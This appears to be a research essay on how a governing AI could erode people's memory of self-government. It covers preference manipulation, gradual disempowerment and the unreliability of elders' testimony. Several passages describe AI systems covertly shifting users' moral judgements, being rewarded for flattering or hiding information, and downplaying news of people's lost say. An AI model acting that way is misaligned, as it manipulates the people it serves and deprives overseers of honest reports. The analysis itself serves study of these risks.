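The decline of religion in East Germany suggests that institutions alone can't be relied on to preserve an earlier way of life. In 1950 more than nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church, and by 1990 only about three in ten did. The churches stayed legal throughout and kept their own buildings and clergy. But from the 1950s the state promoted a secular coming-of-age ceremony, the *Jugendweihe*, for 14-year-olds who would otherwise have been confirmed. Young people who refused it risked their chances of higher education, and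 within about a decade nearly all of them took part.

When the state pressure ended, most East German families did not go back to church. Many still freely choose the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony. Church people in the region say their neighbours have forgotten that they have forgotten God. Other European countries became less religious without a dictatorship, so some of the decline would have happened anyway, but it was much steeper in East Germany than in West Germany. Estonians kept their songs but also largely gave up their churches.

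The traditions that lasted had people who kept practising them and occasions when others could join in. Ukrainian Catholics had both in their secret masses. An open ban also seems to have helped, because taking part then became a way to oppose the authorities. East German families who accepted the *Jugendweihe* still had a party, a speech and a visit from relatives, and most of them probably felt no great loss. Like the *Jugendweihe*, the governing AI's consultation replaces an older tradition, in this case the town meeting, without forbidding it. This pattern comes from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it properly.

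### Privacy as a lost norm

Privacy in the United States is a case that involved no dictator or plan. A column in The Tech (2010), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea of shifting baselines to it. The column argued that students who had grown up in a "virtually privacy-free reality" were more relaxed about their personal information than their parents, for whom sharing less had been normal.

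Schneier and Raghavan give an example from the security profession. Microsoft announced that it had caught state-backed hackers misusing its AI tools, which suggested that it was watching its users. Some people objected to calling this "spying", because everyone expects a cloud provider to monitor its customers. Schneier and Raghavan answer that people expect this only because their baseline has shifted. Software used to run on a person's own computer without reporting anything to its maker.

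The loss of privacy has been compared with fish populations that fell by 80% three times in a row, leaving 0.8% of the original population, though nobody has equivalent figures for privacy.

American law makes the problem worse. The Supreme Court has long held that a person's right to privacy depends on a reasonable expectation of it. If people get used to surveillance and expect less privacy, courts may protect less of it, and the next generation will start with less protection. A governing AI that consulted citizens' current expectations before deciding what it owed them would create the same loop.

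Expectations may be harder to change than this suggests. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, surveyed the public before and after the ruling. People expected more privacy in their phones immediately afterwards, but the effect was small and limited to the 40% who had heard of the decision. A year later it had disappeared. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that popular expectations of privacy are far more stable than most judges and commentators assume.

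This is good evidence against the idea that people simply follow the courts, but weaker evidence against a generational shift. The surveys covered about two years and tested one news story, while Schneier and Raghavan are writing about what people live with every day from childhood. Both findings could be true if daily experience sets people's expectations and legal announcements hardly affect them. In that case, declaring a norm once in a constitution would do little to protect it.

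People can also come to accept a new restriction within a few years, without any change of generation. A reader commenting on Schneier and Raghavan's essay recalls that fellow students were outraged when Microsoft began requiring activation for copies of Windows XP. A couple of them switched to an older version for a while, then went back to the new releases and apparently stopped caring. They may have remembered the old arrangement and just decided that holding on to it was not worth the trouble.

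### Borders, rivals and exiles

Every dictatorship in these cases had neighbours that worked differently. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which gave them a second baseline. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that East Germans who could receive Western television were more satisfied with their own regime than those in the few areas without a signal, probably because it entertained them. Even so, people knew that another way of running a country existed, and in 1989 many of them left for it. If one AI governed the whole world, or if every country used a similar one, nobody could learn what a town meeting was like by watching another country.

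Exiles kept some traditions going when people at home could not. The head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church led it from Rome after his release from a Soviet camp in 1963. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, and Baltic diplomats kept offices open in the US for half a century on behalf of governments that no longer existed. When independence returned, some people abroad had never stopped acting as if it would. Under a world government run by an AI, exiles would have nowhere to go, though a community that chose to live without the AI's services might keep traditions going in a similar way.

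Time is probably the largest difference. East Germany lasted 41 years and Soviet rule in Estonia about 50, both well inside Assmann's limit of 80 to 100 years. An Estonian who was 14 when the Soviet army arrived in 1940 was 65 when her country became independent again, and could tell her grandchildren about the first republic from memory. The survival of Estonian traditions is therefore weak evidence of what would be left after 200 years under an AI. North Korea, founded in 1948, is approaching the limit, but it is too closed for anyone to survey its people properly, and the order that preceded it was Japanese colonial rule.

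These regimes also gave people reasons to remember. Shortages and informers reminded East Germans every day that something was wrong, and people sang some songs partly because officials had censored them. The governing AI in the thought experiment runs good hospitals and bans nothing. Its citizens could borrow the minutes of the old town meetings from any library, so no one would need to copy them in secret or hide them from the police.

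## How could a governing AI cause this forgetting, or prevent it?

Communist and other governments used textbooks, police and youth ceremonies to change what people took for granted. A governing AI would talk to its citizens every day, help raise their children and do much of their work. Any of these could shift a baseline, even if nobody intended it. Researchers have run experiments on conversation and on skills, and have surveyed children about their use of AI. Claims about the effects on a whole culture rest almost entirely on argument.

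### Changing people's judgement in conversation

Suppose a resident asks the AI whether it was wrong to put a road through an orchard without a vote. After five minutes of reasonable conversation, she may think the decision less wrong than she did before.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties. Participants rated eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 without revealing its aim. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether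 the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Conversation | People | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often express such changes as Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the spread of the scores, and they usually call 0.8 large. Teng and colleagues report values of 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency, and for strictness 1.58 straight after the conversation and more than 2 two weeks later. These effects are large by that convention, but the shifts themselves were between half a point and a point and a half on a nine-point scale, and the sample was small.

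A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, so anyone who then spent five minutes thinking about an act might have moderated a hasty answer without being persuaded of anything. The neutral conversations can't rule this out because they were about cats and dogs. The two-week result is weaker still, because initial ratings above 5 had also fallen by the follow-up among people who had neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues point out that ratings had dropped earlier and stayed down after the persuasive conversations, but it's unclear how much of the lasting change the chatbot caused.

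Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. They infer this because people found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, but asking participants directly would have been a better test. Warning people may not help much. Teng and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers had told them about the bias.

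A governing AI could persuade people without anyone instructing it to. If it gave too little weight to people deciding things for themselves, its explanations would reflect that in every conversation, for decades, whereas the experiment tested twenty minutes. But the participants' wish to punish the people in the stories hardly changed, so a shift in judgement may not alter what people demand. Someone who now thinks the orchard road less wrong also still remembers that the town used to vote, so the forgetting would start with what she tells her son about the voting.

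### Children who grow up with AI

Her son might ask the AI instead. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, the journalist Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% of young people did, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

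Young people who treated AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonely, or something else explains both. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Younger children confide in chatbots too. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, an early 2026 survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries found that 51% thought it was easy to discuss mental health and personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 61% for parents and 68% for friends. If children take their questions to an AI instead of their grandparents, the transmission weight (the share of a generation's baseline that comes from its elders) falls, unless the AI passes on what the grandparents would have told them. However, these surveys asked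 about personal troubles, and did not ask young people whom they would ask about how life used to be, or what they consider normal.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* proposes that people who grow up with AI start from different assumptions about persons and machines. It mentions some supporting data showing that younger people are more willing to attribute sentience to current systems. It also suggests that older people who change their minds may find the change more unsettling. That would make them good witnesses to the shift, since people tend to remember being unsettled.

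The surveys cannot test the idea properly, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the youngest people in Gallup's sample were about 11. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their core values early in life, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If he was right, any effect on values would take a long time to show. The first people born after ChatGPT's release will turn 18 at the end of 2040.

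### Skills lost and skills never learned

The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is better. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the colon. It compared examinations the doctors did without the AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

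The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. It also covers only one task over a few months. Still, each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, so one might have expected their skill to last longer.

Young people can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it, and they did not think they had learned less. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could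 use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Among those with the assistant, participants who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

The Polish doctors could in principle have noticed their decline, because their hospitals had a figure for their earlier performance. The Turkish pupils had no such figure and knew only that they had done very well with the chatbot. If every class used a chatbot, the teachers would have no class without one to compare with, and might conclude that the exam had become too hard.

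A skill can also disappear before AI has taken it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop paying to develop abilities that they expect AI to make unnecessary. Few people would train to chair town meetings if they expected the AI to replace the meetings in ten years. The meetings would then get worse, giving people a reason to replace them sooner. This is an economic argument without measurements, though people choosing a degree today may recognise the incentive.

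*The Generational Long View of AI* treats the outcome as depending on whether "silent cognitive erosion" is stronger than the forces that restore people's capacity for judgement. This is a sensible way to frame the problem, but the framework contains no data, so it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

Losing a skill is different from losing a baseline, and the experiments measure only skills. The two are connected, because people often need a skill to see that something has gone wrong. If nobody in a town can plan a road, nobody can check whether the AI's route is the cheapest, though they don't need any skill to notice that there was no vote.

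### One system everywhere

East Germans could compare their country with West Germany. A single AI everywhere, or several that gave similar advice, would end such comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes what people produce more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask an AI for ideas. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories also resembled each other more, a loss that appeared only when somebody compared them. Teng and colleagues' chatbot also brought strict and lenient people closer together, although only because the researchers had designed it to. The short-story experiment is weak evidence about forms of government.

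Uniformity might also remove a check on harmful customs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, in the past, communities with very harmful customs tended to fail in competition with others, and their customs disappeared with them. This safeguard was crude, because competition rewards whatever helps a community survive, and communities with admirable customs have also lost to better-armed neighbours. Without any competition, though, a bad custom could last as long as the AI supported it.

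Government by AI doesn't have to be uniform. A governing AI could leave a dozen districts to run their own roads and hospitals, much as a drug trial leaves some patients untreated, and publish how the districts compared. Its designers would have to require this from the start, because an AI that optimized mainly for good roads would treat such districts as wasteful.

### When culture no longer depends on people

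*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that societies have served human interests as well as they have for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and societies depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and raise children. Rulers who completely ignored their subjects' needs would have had no army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does this work, societies will no longer depend on people, and deliberate steering will also become less effective.

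Kulveit and colleagues apply this to culture, by which they mean beliefs, values and customs as well as art. Customs and ideas have so far needed people to repeat them, so one that killed or exhausted everyone who held it could not spread far. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, an idea can spread because it is easy for AI systems to reproduce. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

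A culture can lose influence while it seems to flourish. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures have little power over the states they live in. Citizens under a governing AI might similarly hold a town-meeting festival every summer, with costumes and food, but have no more say over their roads than anyone else. A survey that asked whether they valued their civic traditions would get enthusiastic answers and would not reveal this loss of influence.

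In this argument, ordinary competition would be enough, even without a single governing AI or a value error, because firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. The argument relies on history and analogy, and hardly any of it has been measured. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn to resist harmful ideas. But this would make forgetting less likely, because faster change is easier to notice. In the earlier model, a person notices a loss of 2% a year before she is 30 but never notices a loss of 0.1%. Rapid cultural change under AI would probably leave many people angry by the age of 30, which is a different danger from forgetting.

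### Whose preferences should the AI follow?

If people's wants depend on what the AI has already done, then the AI changes the wants it is trying to satisfy. The obvious remedy, having the AI keep asking people what they want, would only record those changed wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI that makes decisions, there are states of the world, actions that change them, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written $\theta$, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. An AI that plans $H$ steps ahead tries to maximise

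$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which $\theta$ does the scoring, and that is an ethical choice. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making it and find serious problems with all of them.

The main example is Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more.

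Suppose the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, roughly as a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. Converting him loses 100 points at the first step, because he hates it, and gains 100 at every step after that. Over three steps or more, the best plan is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple cases in which the change is irreversible, that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person would score things sufficiently higher on average afterward than he ever could without it. A governing AI might plan for centuries. One generation would resent losing its vote and the next ten would be content, so taking the vote away would produce a higher total score.

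An AI could instead score everything by what people want at the end, on the grounds that they know better in hindsight. This is worse for Bob, because the AI ignores his original wishes and a single step is enough to justify converting him. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a chatbot for flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

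Scoring the AI by people's initial preferences seems to remove its incentive to change them. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later has doubts, this AI will try to restore his old beliefs. An AI scored by the preferences of 1800 would have done the same to slave owners who were beginning to feel ashamed. Such an AI might also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The AI would get him to become a poet and remain one, because that is what he originally wanted.

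Retraining the AI from time to time might not help, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people whom the AI has already changed may ask to stay as they are. Retraining can also make a small error grow, as a variation on the earlier model shows. Suppose the founders want to make 1,000 decisions for themselves, and the AI always leaves people 5% fewer than they ask for. If its target stays at 1,000, every generation gets 950. If each generation instead asks for the number it grew up with, and the AI takes that as its new target, the same 5% error compounds, and the eighth generation after the founders asks for 663 and gets 630. Elders slow this decline. With a transmission weight of 0.5, the eighth generation asks for 817 and gets 776.

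Each of the other five rules tries to avoid these problems:

| Rule | What the AI does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by what people would have wanted by then if there were no AI | Cannot help people improve on those wants, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | Follows current wants, but may not change how wants would have developed without it | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
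| Myopic | Looks only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards tricks that pay off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Scores everything by one set of wants that somebody judges correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Acts only if every set of wants that people could come to have rates the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

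The natural-shifts and constrained rules require an estimate of what people would have wanted without the AI. After a century of AI rule, with no independent society left for comparison, that estimate would be guesswork. These rules would also do little about ordinary shifting baselines, because people forget earlier conditions even without AI. Taken literally, a ban on influence could stop the AI from reminding people what they had lost, since a reminder might change what they want. Inaction is also a strange standard for a government, because if an AI already runs the hospitals, doing nothing means closing them.

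Carroll and colleagues deliberately kept their examples simple. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but not that it usually would. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. They also expect that the model could describe a whole society's changing preferences, but leave that for later work.

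*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers stop looking for the right target and instead regulate how AI influences the development of people's preferences. Among other conditions, people should endorse the changes in their values on reflection, and the changes should rest on good information and not involve manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to basic values. A designer could use these layers to let the AI update bus timetables from this week's complaints, but require something like a constitutional amendment before it changed its view of how much say citizens should have. This would slow the compounding error without permanently freezing people's values. The error would still compound, because the people voting on the amendment would have grown up with the shortfall.

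### What an honest AI could do

So far the AI has looked like a threat to people's baselines, but it could also protect them better than any human institution has.

Town clerks lose minutes, and ministries change their definitions, so this year's figures no longer match last year's. An AI could count every public decision by the same rule for 200 years. If a definition changed, it could continue the old series alongside the new one. It could also interview everyone who had attended a meeting before the last one closed. It would have no career or party to protect, so it might report its own past mistakes more readily than an official would.

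The AI could also bring the record to people's attention, since most people do not consult archives. In a notice about a new road, it could include that residents would once have voted on it, how close such votes used to be, and what people on each side had said. It could tell each 20-year-old how many decisions her parents, grandparents and great-grandparents had made at her age. Unlike elders' stories, these figures would not lose detail with retelling.

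Some evidence suggests that people would listen. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had over 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Bob's AI could therefore work in the other direction. If five minutes with a chatbot can shift a moral judgement for two weeks, as Teng and colleagues' results suggest, five minutes on the history of town meetings might do so too.

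Finally, an honest AI could warn people in advance. Before the first meeting became a consultation, it could tell residents that each step would seem small, that a series of such steps would leave their great-grandchildren with a third of the decisions residents make now, and that those great-grandchildren would probably not mind. The founders could then decide with the whole series of changes in view, which no later generation could do.

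If all this worked, the fourth premise of the original argument, that nothing else restores the earlier reference point, would be false. People might still hear the full account and not care, but that would be a disagreement about values rather than forgetting.

The AI would be describing a culture that it was also shaping. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the machine-learning methods researchers use to measure culture are now also the basis of systems that act within it. They propose an "uncertainty principle", by which more precise measurements of a culture's present state go with worse predictions of where it is heading. The comparison with physics is loose, but after a century of reminders from the AI, a survey of what citizens thought about self-government would partly measure what the AI had taught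 them. This could badly distort an account of why people had wanted to vote, though it would hardly affect a count of their votes.

### Which value errors would leave the AI honest?

The honest-AI reply depends on an AI being able to report accurately what happened even when it is wrong about what matters. This is plausible for some errors. An AI that gave too little weight to songbirds, or too much to economic growth, would have no particular reason to misreport anything. Its figures would show fewer birds every decade, and citizens who cared about birds could object.

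It works less well for the error in the thought experiment, where the AI gives slightly too little weight to people deciding things for themselves. Such an AI would not lie. If a resident asked how many votes there used to be, it would give her the right number. But an AI that talks to millions of people has to choose what to mention, partly by importance, and one that underrates self-government would also underrate news of its decline. It would tell residents promptly about late buses but put the disappearance of their votes in an appendix. The AI would still be honest, but it would be less candid, because it would volunteer too little about the subject residents most needed to hear about.

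An AI might also lack the concept of what was lost. If it understood a decision only as a search for the best answer, it could truthfully report that decisions had improved every decade since it took over. It would record routes, costs and complaints without error, but not whether the town had the right to choose.

Errors about how much happiness or approval matters threaten an AI's honesty directly, so the forgetting and the AI's silence about it would have the same cause. If reading about what their ancestors had made people sadder, an AI that gave too much weight to contentment would have a reason to soften the story or keep putting off telling it. If its training rewarded it for satisfied citizens, it would face a pressure like the one Carroll and colleagues describe in chatbots, which can get better ratings by hiding information.

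The founders could reduce the risk by fixing what the AI must count and when it must tell people, and by having an outside body check the results, so that the reports don't depend on the AI's own judgment of what matters. This would deal with the AI that puts lost votes in an appendix, because the AI would no longer choose where to report them. It would help with a missing concept only if the founders thought to write that concept down.

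They would be well placed to do so, since they still held town meetings. Before handing over any power, they could ask the AI to describe what the town would lose if the meetings stopped, and show the answer to people who attended them. If the answer covered the cost of roads and the length of the speeches but left out the man with the orchard looking at his neighbours while they voted, one of those people would probably notice.

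## Can the people who remember be trusted to say what was lost?

A town that wanted to know what it had given up could easily ask its oldest residents, who attended the meetings. But old people have said for more than two thousand years that things were better in their youth, and some of them must have been wrong.

### A decline that people report everywhere

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people were becoming more or less honest, kind or moral. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so at the end of the period as at the beginning. Between 1996 and 2007, pollsters put 58 such questions to 354,120 people in 59 other countries, and on 86% of them most people also said that morality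 had declined.

Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions that were only about the present, such as whether people had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have got worse. About 4.5 million Americans answered 107 such questions between 1965 and 2020, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers.

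To explain the gap, Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases work together. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the past looks better than it was. The biases should therefore be weaker when people judge those they know personally, or times they cannot remember. In one test, people said that the individuals they knew had become kinder between 2005 and 2020, although they thought people in general had become less kind. In another, 387 people rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

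| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the respondent's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the respondent was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

So people thought the decline began around the time they were born. Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, repeated this test with 533 people and found the same pattern, but did not test whether the decline was real.

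A real decline combined with shifting baselines could produce the same complaints. In the earlier model of a steady loss, the share of adults who notice it never grows. People who know only their own lifetimes would also date the decline to their birth. The case for an illusion therefore rests mainly on the questions about the present, and shifting baselines could affect those too. Someone who expects less respect may keep saying she gets enough. Mastroianni and Gilbert recognise the problem and compare it to people in Los Angeles calling the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, whose meaning hardly changes.

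In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that these questions are too weak to settle the matter. Most of them cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one series that goes back to the 1960s is about whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night, and the answers barely changed while violent crime rose about two and a half times. Alexander suspects the answers stayed steady partly because many people moved to safer suburbs.

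He also points out that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in fifty years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method counts this as negligible. A short calculation shows how that can happen. If trust falls steadily by 15 percentage points, the share of the variation in yes-or-no answers that the year explains is

$$\frac{0.15^2/12}{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.008$$

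or 0.8%, the same figure that Alexander found for the real data. The top of the fraction is the variance due to the trend, and the bottom is the variance among individuals when an average of 37.5% say yes. Individuals differ so much in any one year that even a large trend explains very little. By the same formula, a figure of 0.3% would leave room for a change of about 9 points.

People can trust each other less without having become less trustworthy, and there is some direct evidence that they haven't. Mastroianni told the magazine Nautilus that cooperation had risen by 10 percentage points since 1956 in laboratory games where players choose between a generous and a greedy move. The surveys are fairly convincing evidence that people's reports of decline are unreliable, but weaker evidence that nothing declined.

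### Why today's children seem worse

Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, quote a London minister who complained in 1624 that the young had never been so "sawcie". To find out where such complaints come from, they asked American adults to compare today's children with those they grew up with. Adults with more respect for authority were more likely to think children had become less respectful. Those who did better on a vocabulary test tended to think children were getting less intelligent, although American children's scores on intelligence tests had been rising. Well-read adults were especially likely to say children no longer enjoy reading.

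Protzko and Schooler's explanation is that adults remember little about what other children were like, and fill the gap with what they themselves are like now. In their last experiment, they randomly assigned 1,500 people to be told they were either very well read or very badly read. This false feedback changed how much people remembered enjoying books as children, which in turn had a very small effect on their opinion of children today. It did not change how they remembered their childhood friends. Protzko and Schooler accept that there must be other causes and that children may have got worse in some ways.

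An elder who loves town meetings could make the same mistake and remember everyone loving them. But *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) did not find the expected link for self-sufficiency, which is closer to self-government than reading is. Older people did tend to think children had become less self-sufficient, but people who scored high on self-sufficiency were no more likely to think so than anyone else.

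Elders may also blame the wrong cause. Protzko and Schooler observe in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous* that adults tend to blame the supposed decline of the young on new technology rather than technology that has been around for generations. For the first generation under a governing AI, the AI would be an obvious thing to blame, whether or not it had caused the loss.

### Changes that old people really have seen

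Alexander offers another explanation for why people think morality peaked when they were born. Someone born in 1940 learned that being moral meant going to church, working hard, loving one's country and waiting until marriage to have sex. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and far more people had sex before marriage. This person is right that people live up to the morality of 1940 less than they used to, because most no longer try to. Surveys about muggings and queues would not detect this change.

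Robin Hanson takes this kind of testimony seriously. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he lists changes in values he has seen in his lifetime, including less religion, patriotism and militarism, more parental attention to children, much wider acceptance of homosexuality, and stronger norms against racist language. He finds it strange that Americans won't give up their units of measurement, yet let their deepest values change quickly with nobody in charge of choosing the changes or checking the results.

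Hanson adds that people his age already knew the arguments that others now give for the new values, and rejected them at the time. Only a witness is likely to notice this. If he remembers correctly, it supports his view that argument seldom changes people's values. An old person must then pretend to agree, give up both sets of values, or assume that the elites who promoted the new ones had good reasons. However, people can reject a good argument for a long time. There were sound arguments against slavery centuries before most countries abolished it.

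Many readers would call half of the changes on Hanson's list progress rather than loss, and he mostly claims that values changed without anybody steering them. His claim is easier to defend than a claim of decline, because people are fairly good at noticing change. *The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) reanalysed three studies in which 2,236 Americans estimated how public opinion had changed on dozens of specific issues, such as spanking and gay marriage. The average estimates correlated with the real changes at about 0.7, and when people thought that opinion had moved, they got the direction right 70% of the time.

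An earlier analysis of some of the same data concluded that people have "little idea" how attitudes have changed, because the percentages they estimated were usually wrong. Both conclusions can be true, since someone may know that fewer people approve of spanking than in 1986 without knowing how many approved then. People also underestimated the fastest changes. They were further off on gun laws and climate change, perhaps because they assumed that opinion had moved in the direction they would expect from events. The average age of participants in the three studies was between 36 and 43, and two of the studies asked about a 40-year period, so many participants must have known about the changes from something other than adult memory.

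### When the old and the young disagree

Suppose an 80-year-old says that people have lost half of their decisions since she was 20, and a 20-year-old says that little has changed. If the true loss is 26%, as in the earlier model, nostalgia has led her to nearly double it, and he came of age too late to see it. But there may have been no loss, and she may be remembering a past that was better than the real one. Or the loss may have been 70%, and she has forgotten part of it, like the grandfather who swam in the clear lake. Averaging their estimates gives 25%, which is close if the true loss is 26% but far off if it is zero or 70%.

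Mastroianni and Gilbert found that older people reported a larger total decline than younger people, but the same decline per year. The old and the young may therefore disagree because the old have more years to report on, as in the studies of fishers, rather than because of nostalgia.

Nostalgia could partly offset generational amnesia, though not usefully. Suppose elders in the earlier model supply half of each new generation's baseline but exaggerate the past by 10% every time they describe it. The largest loss people ever perceive rises from 13% to 25%, which is closer to the truth. But if nothing had been lost, the same exaggeration would make people believe they had lost 10%.

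### How to check a witness

The most direct check is to compare what people remember with what they said at the time. *Learning from the past?* did this in Germany, asking people about the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and then asking them at the end of 2022 to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how worried they had been and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people underestimated both. The errors were largest among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. People who support or oppose a governing AI would presumably also misremember life before it in opposite directions.

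People also forget that they have changed their minds. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) found that voters recalling their earlier political positions underestimated how far they had moved. A man who now thinks road votes are pointless may sincerely say that he always thought so. This will matter less if people's views seldom change. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people's party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades. But East Germans' views of the state changed considerably within a few years of reunification, and a governing AI might be a similar upheaval.

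Even vivid memories lose accuracy within a few years. *Memory Distortions Develop Over Time* compared students' later recollections of how they heard the O. J. Simpson murder verdict with the accounts they gave three days after it. Half of the recollections were highly accurate after 15 months and only 29% after 32 months, but nobody has a comparable figure for sixty years.

People seem to remember the direction of a change better than the amounts. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* found that people who had worked from home misremembered how productive they had been at a given time, but remembered fairly reliably whether their productivity had risen or fallen. A witness who recalls that the town used to have more say may therefore deserve more trust than one who recalls that it had three times as much.

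Questions about specific practices also help. *The Relationship of Neighborhood Walking Behavior to Duration of Aging in Place* cites a study of 451 adults who recalled their past physical activity about as accurately after ten years as after one. It also cites a study that found no difference in long-term recall between people in their twenties and people around 70. But people are less reliable about acts that reflect well on them. Smith (1982), in *Discrepancies in Past Presidential Vote*, notes that surveys consistently find more people claiming to have voted, and to have voted for the winner, than really did. An interviewer might learn more by asking who chaired the meetings and how long the meetings lasted than by asking whether the witness went.

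It also helps to ask witnesses what has improved. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's polls, 59% of Americans said the treatment of African Americans had got better, and half said the same about gay people. A witness who reports both improvements and losses is at least not judging everything to have got worse. But a witness who reports only losses could still be right about each of them.

### One elder's claim about town meetings

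Marta is 85 and says, "The whole town used to run itself, and now nobody decides anything." Sixty years ago, just before the AI took over, she answered a survey about town meetings. A researcher now asks her the same questions about that year, and compares her answers with the survey and the minutes (all the figures are invented):

| | Marta at 25 | Marta's recollection at 85 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
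| Meetings held that year | 6 | about 12 | 6 |
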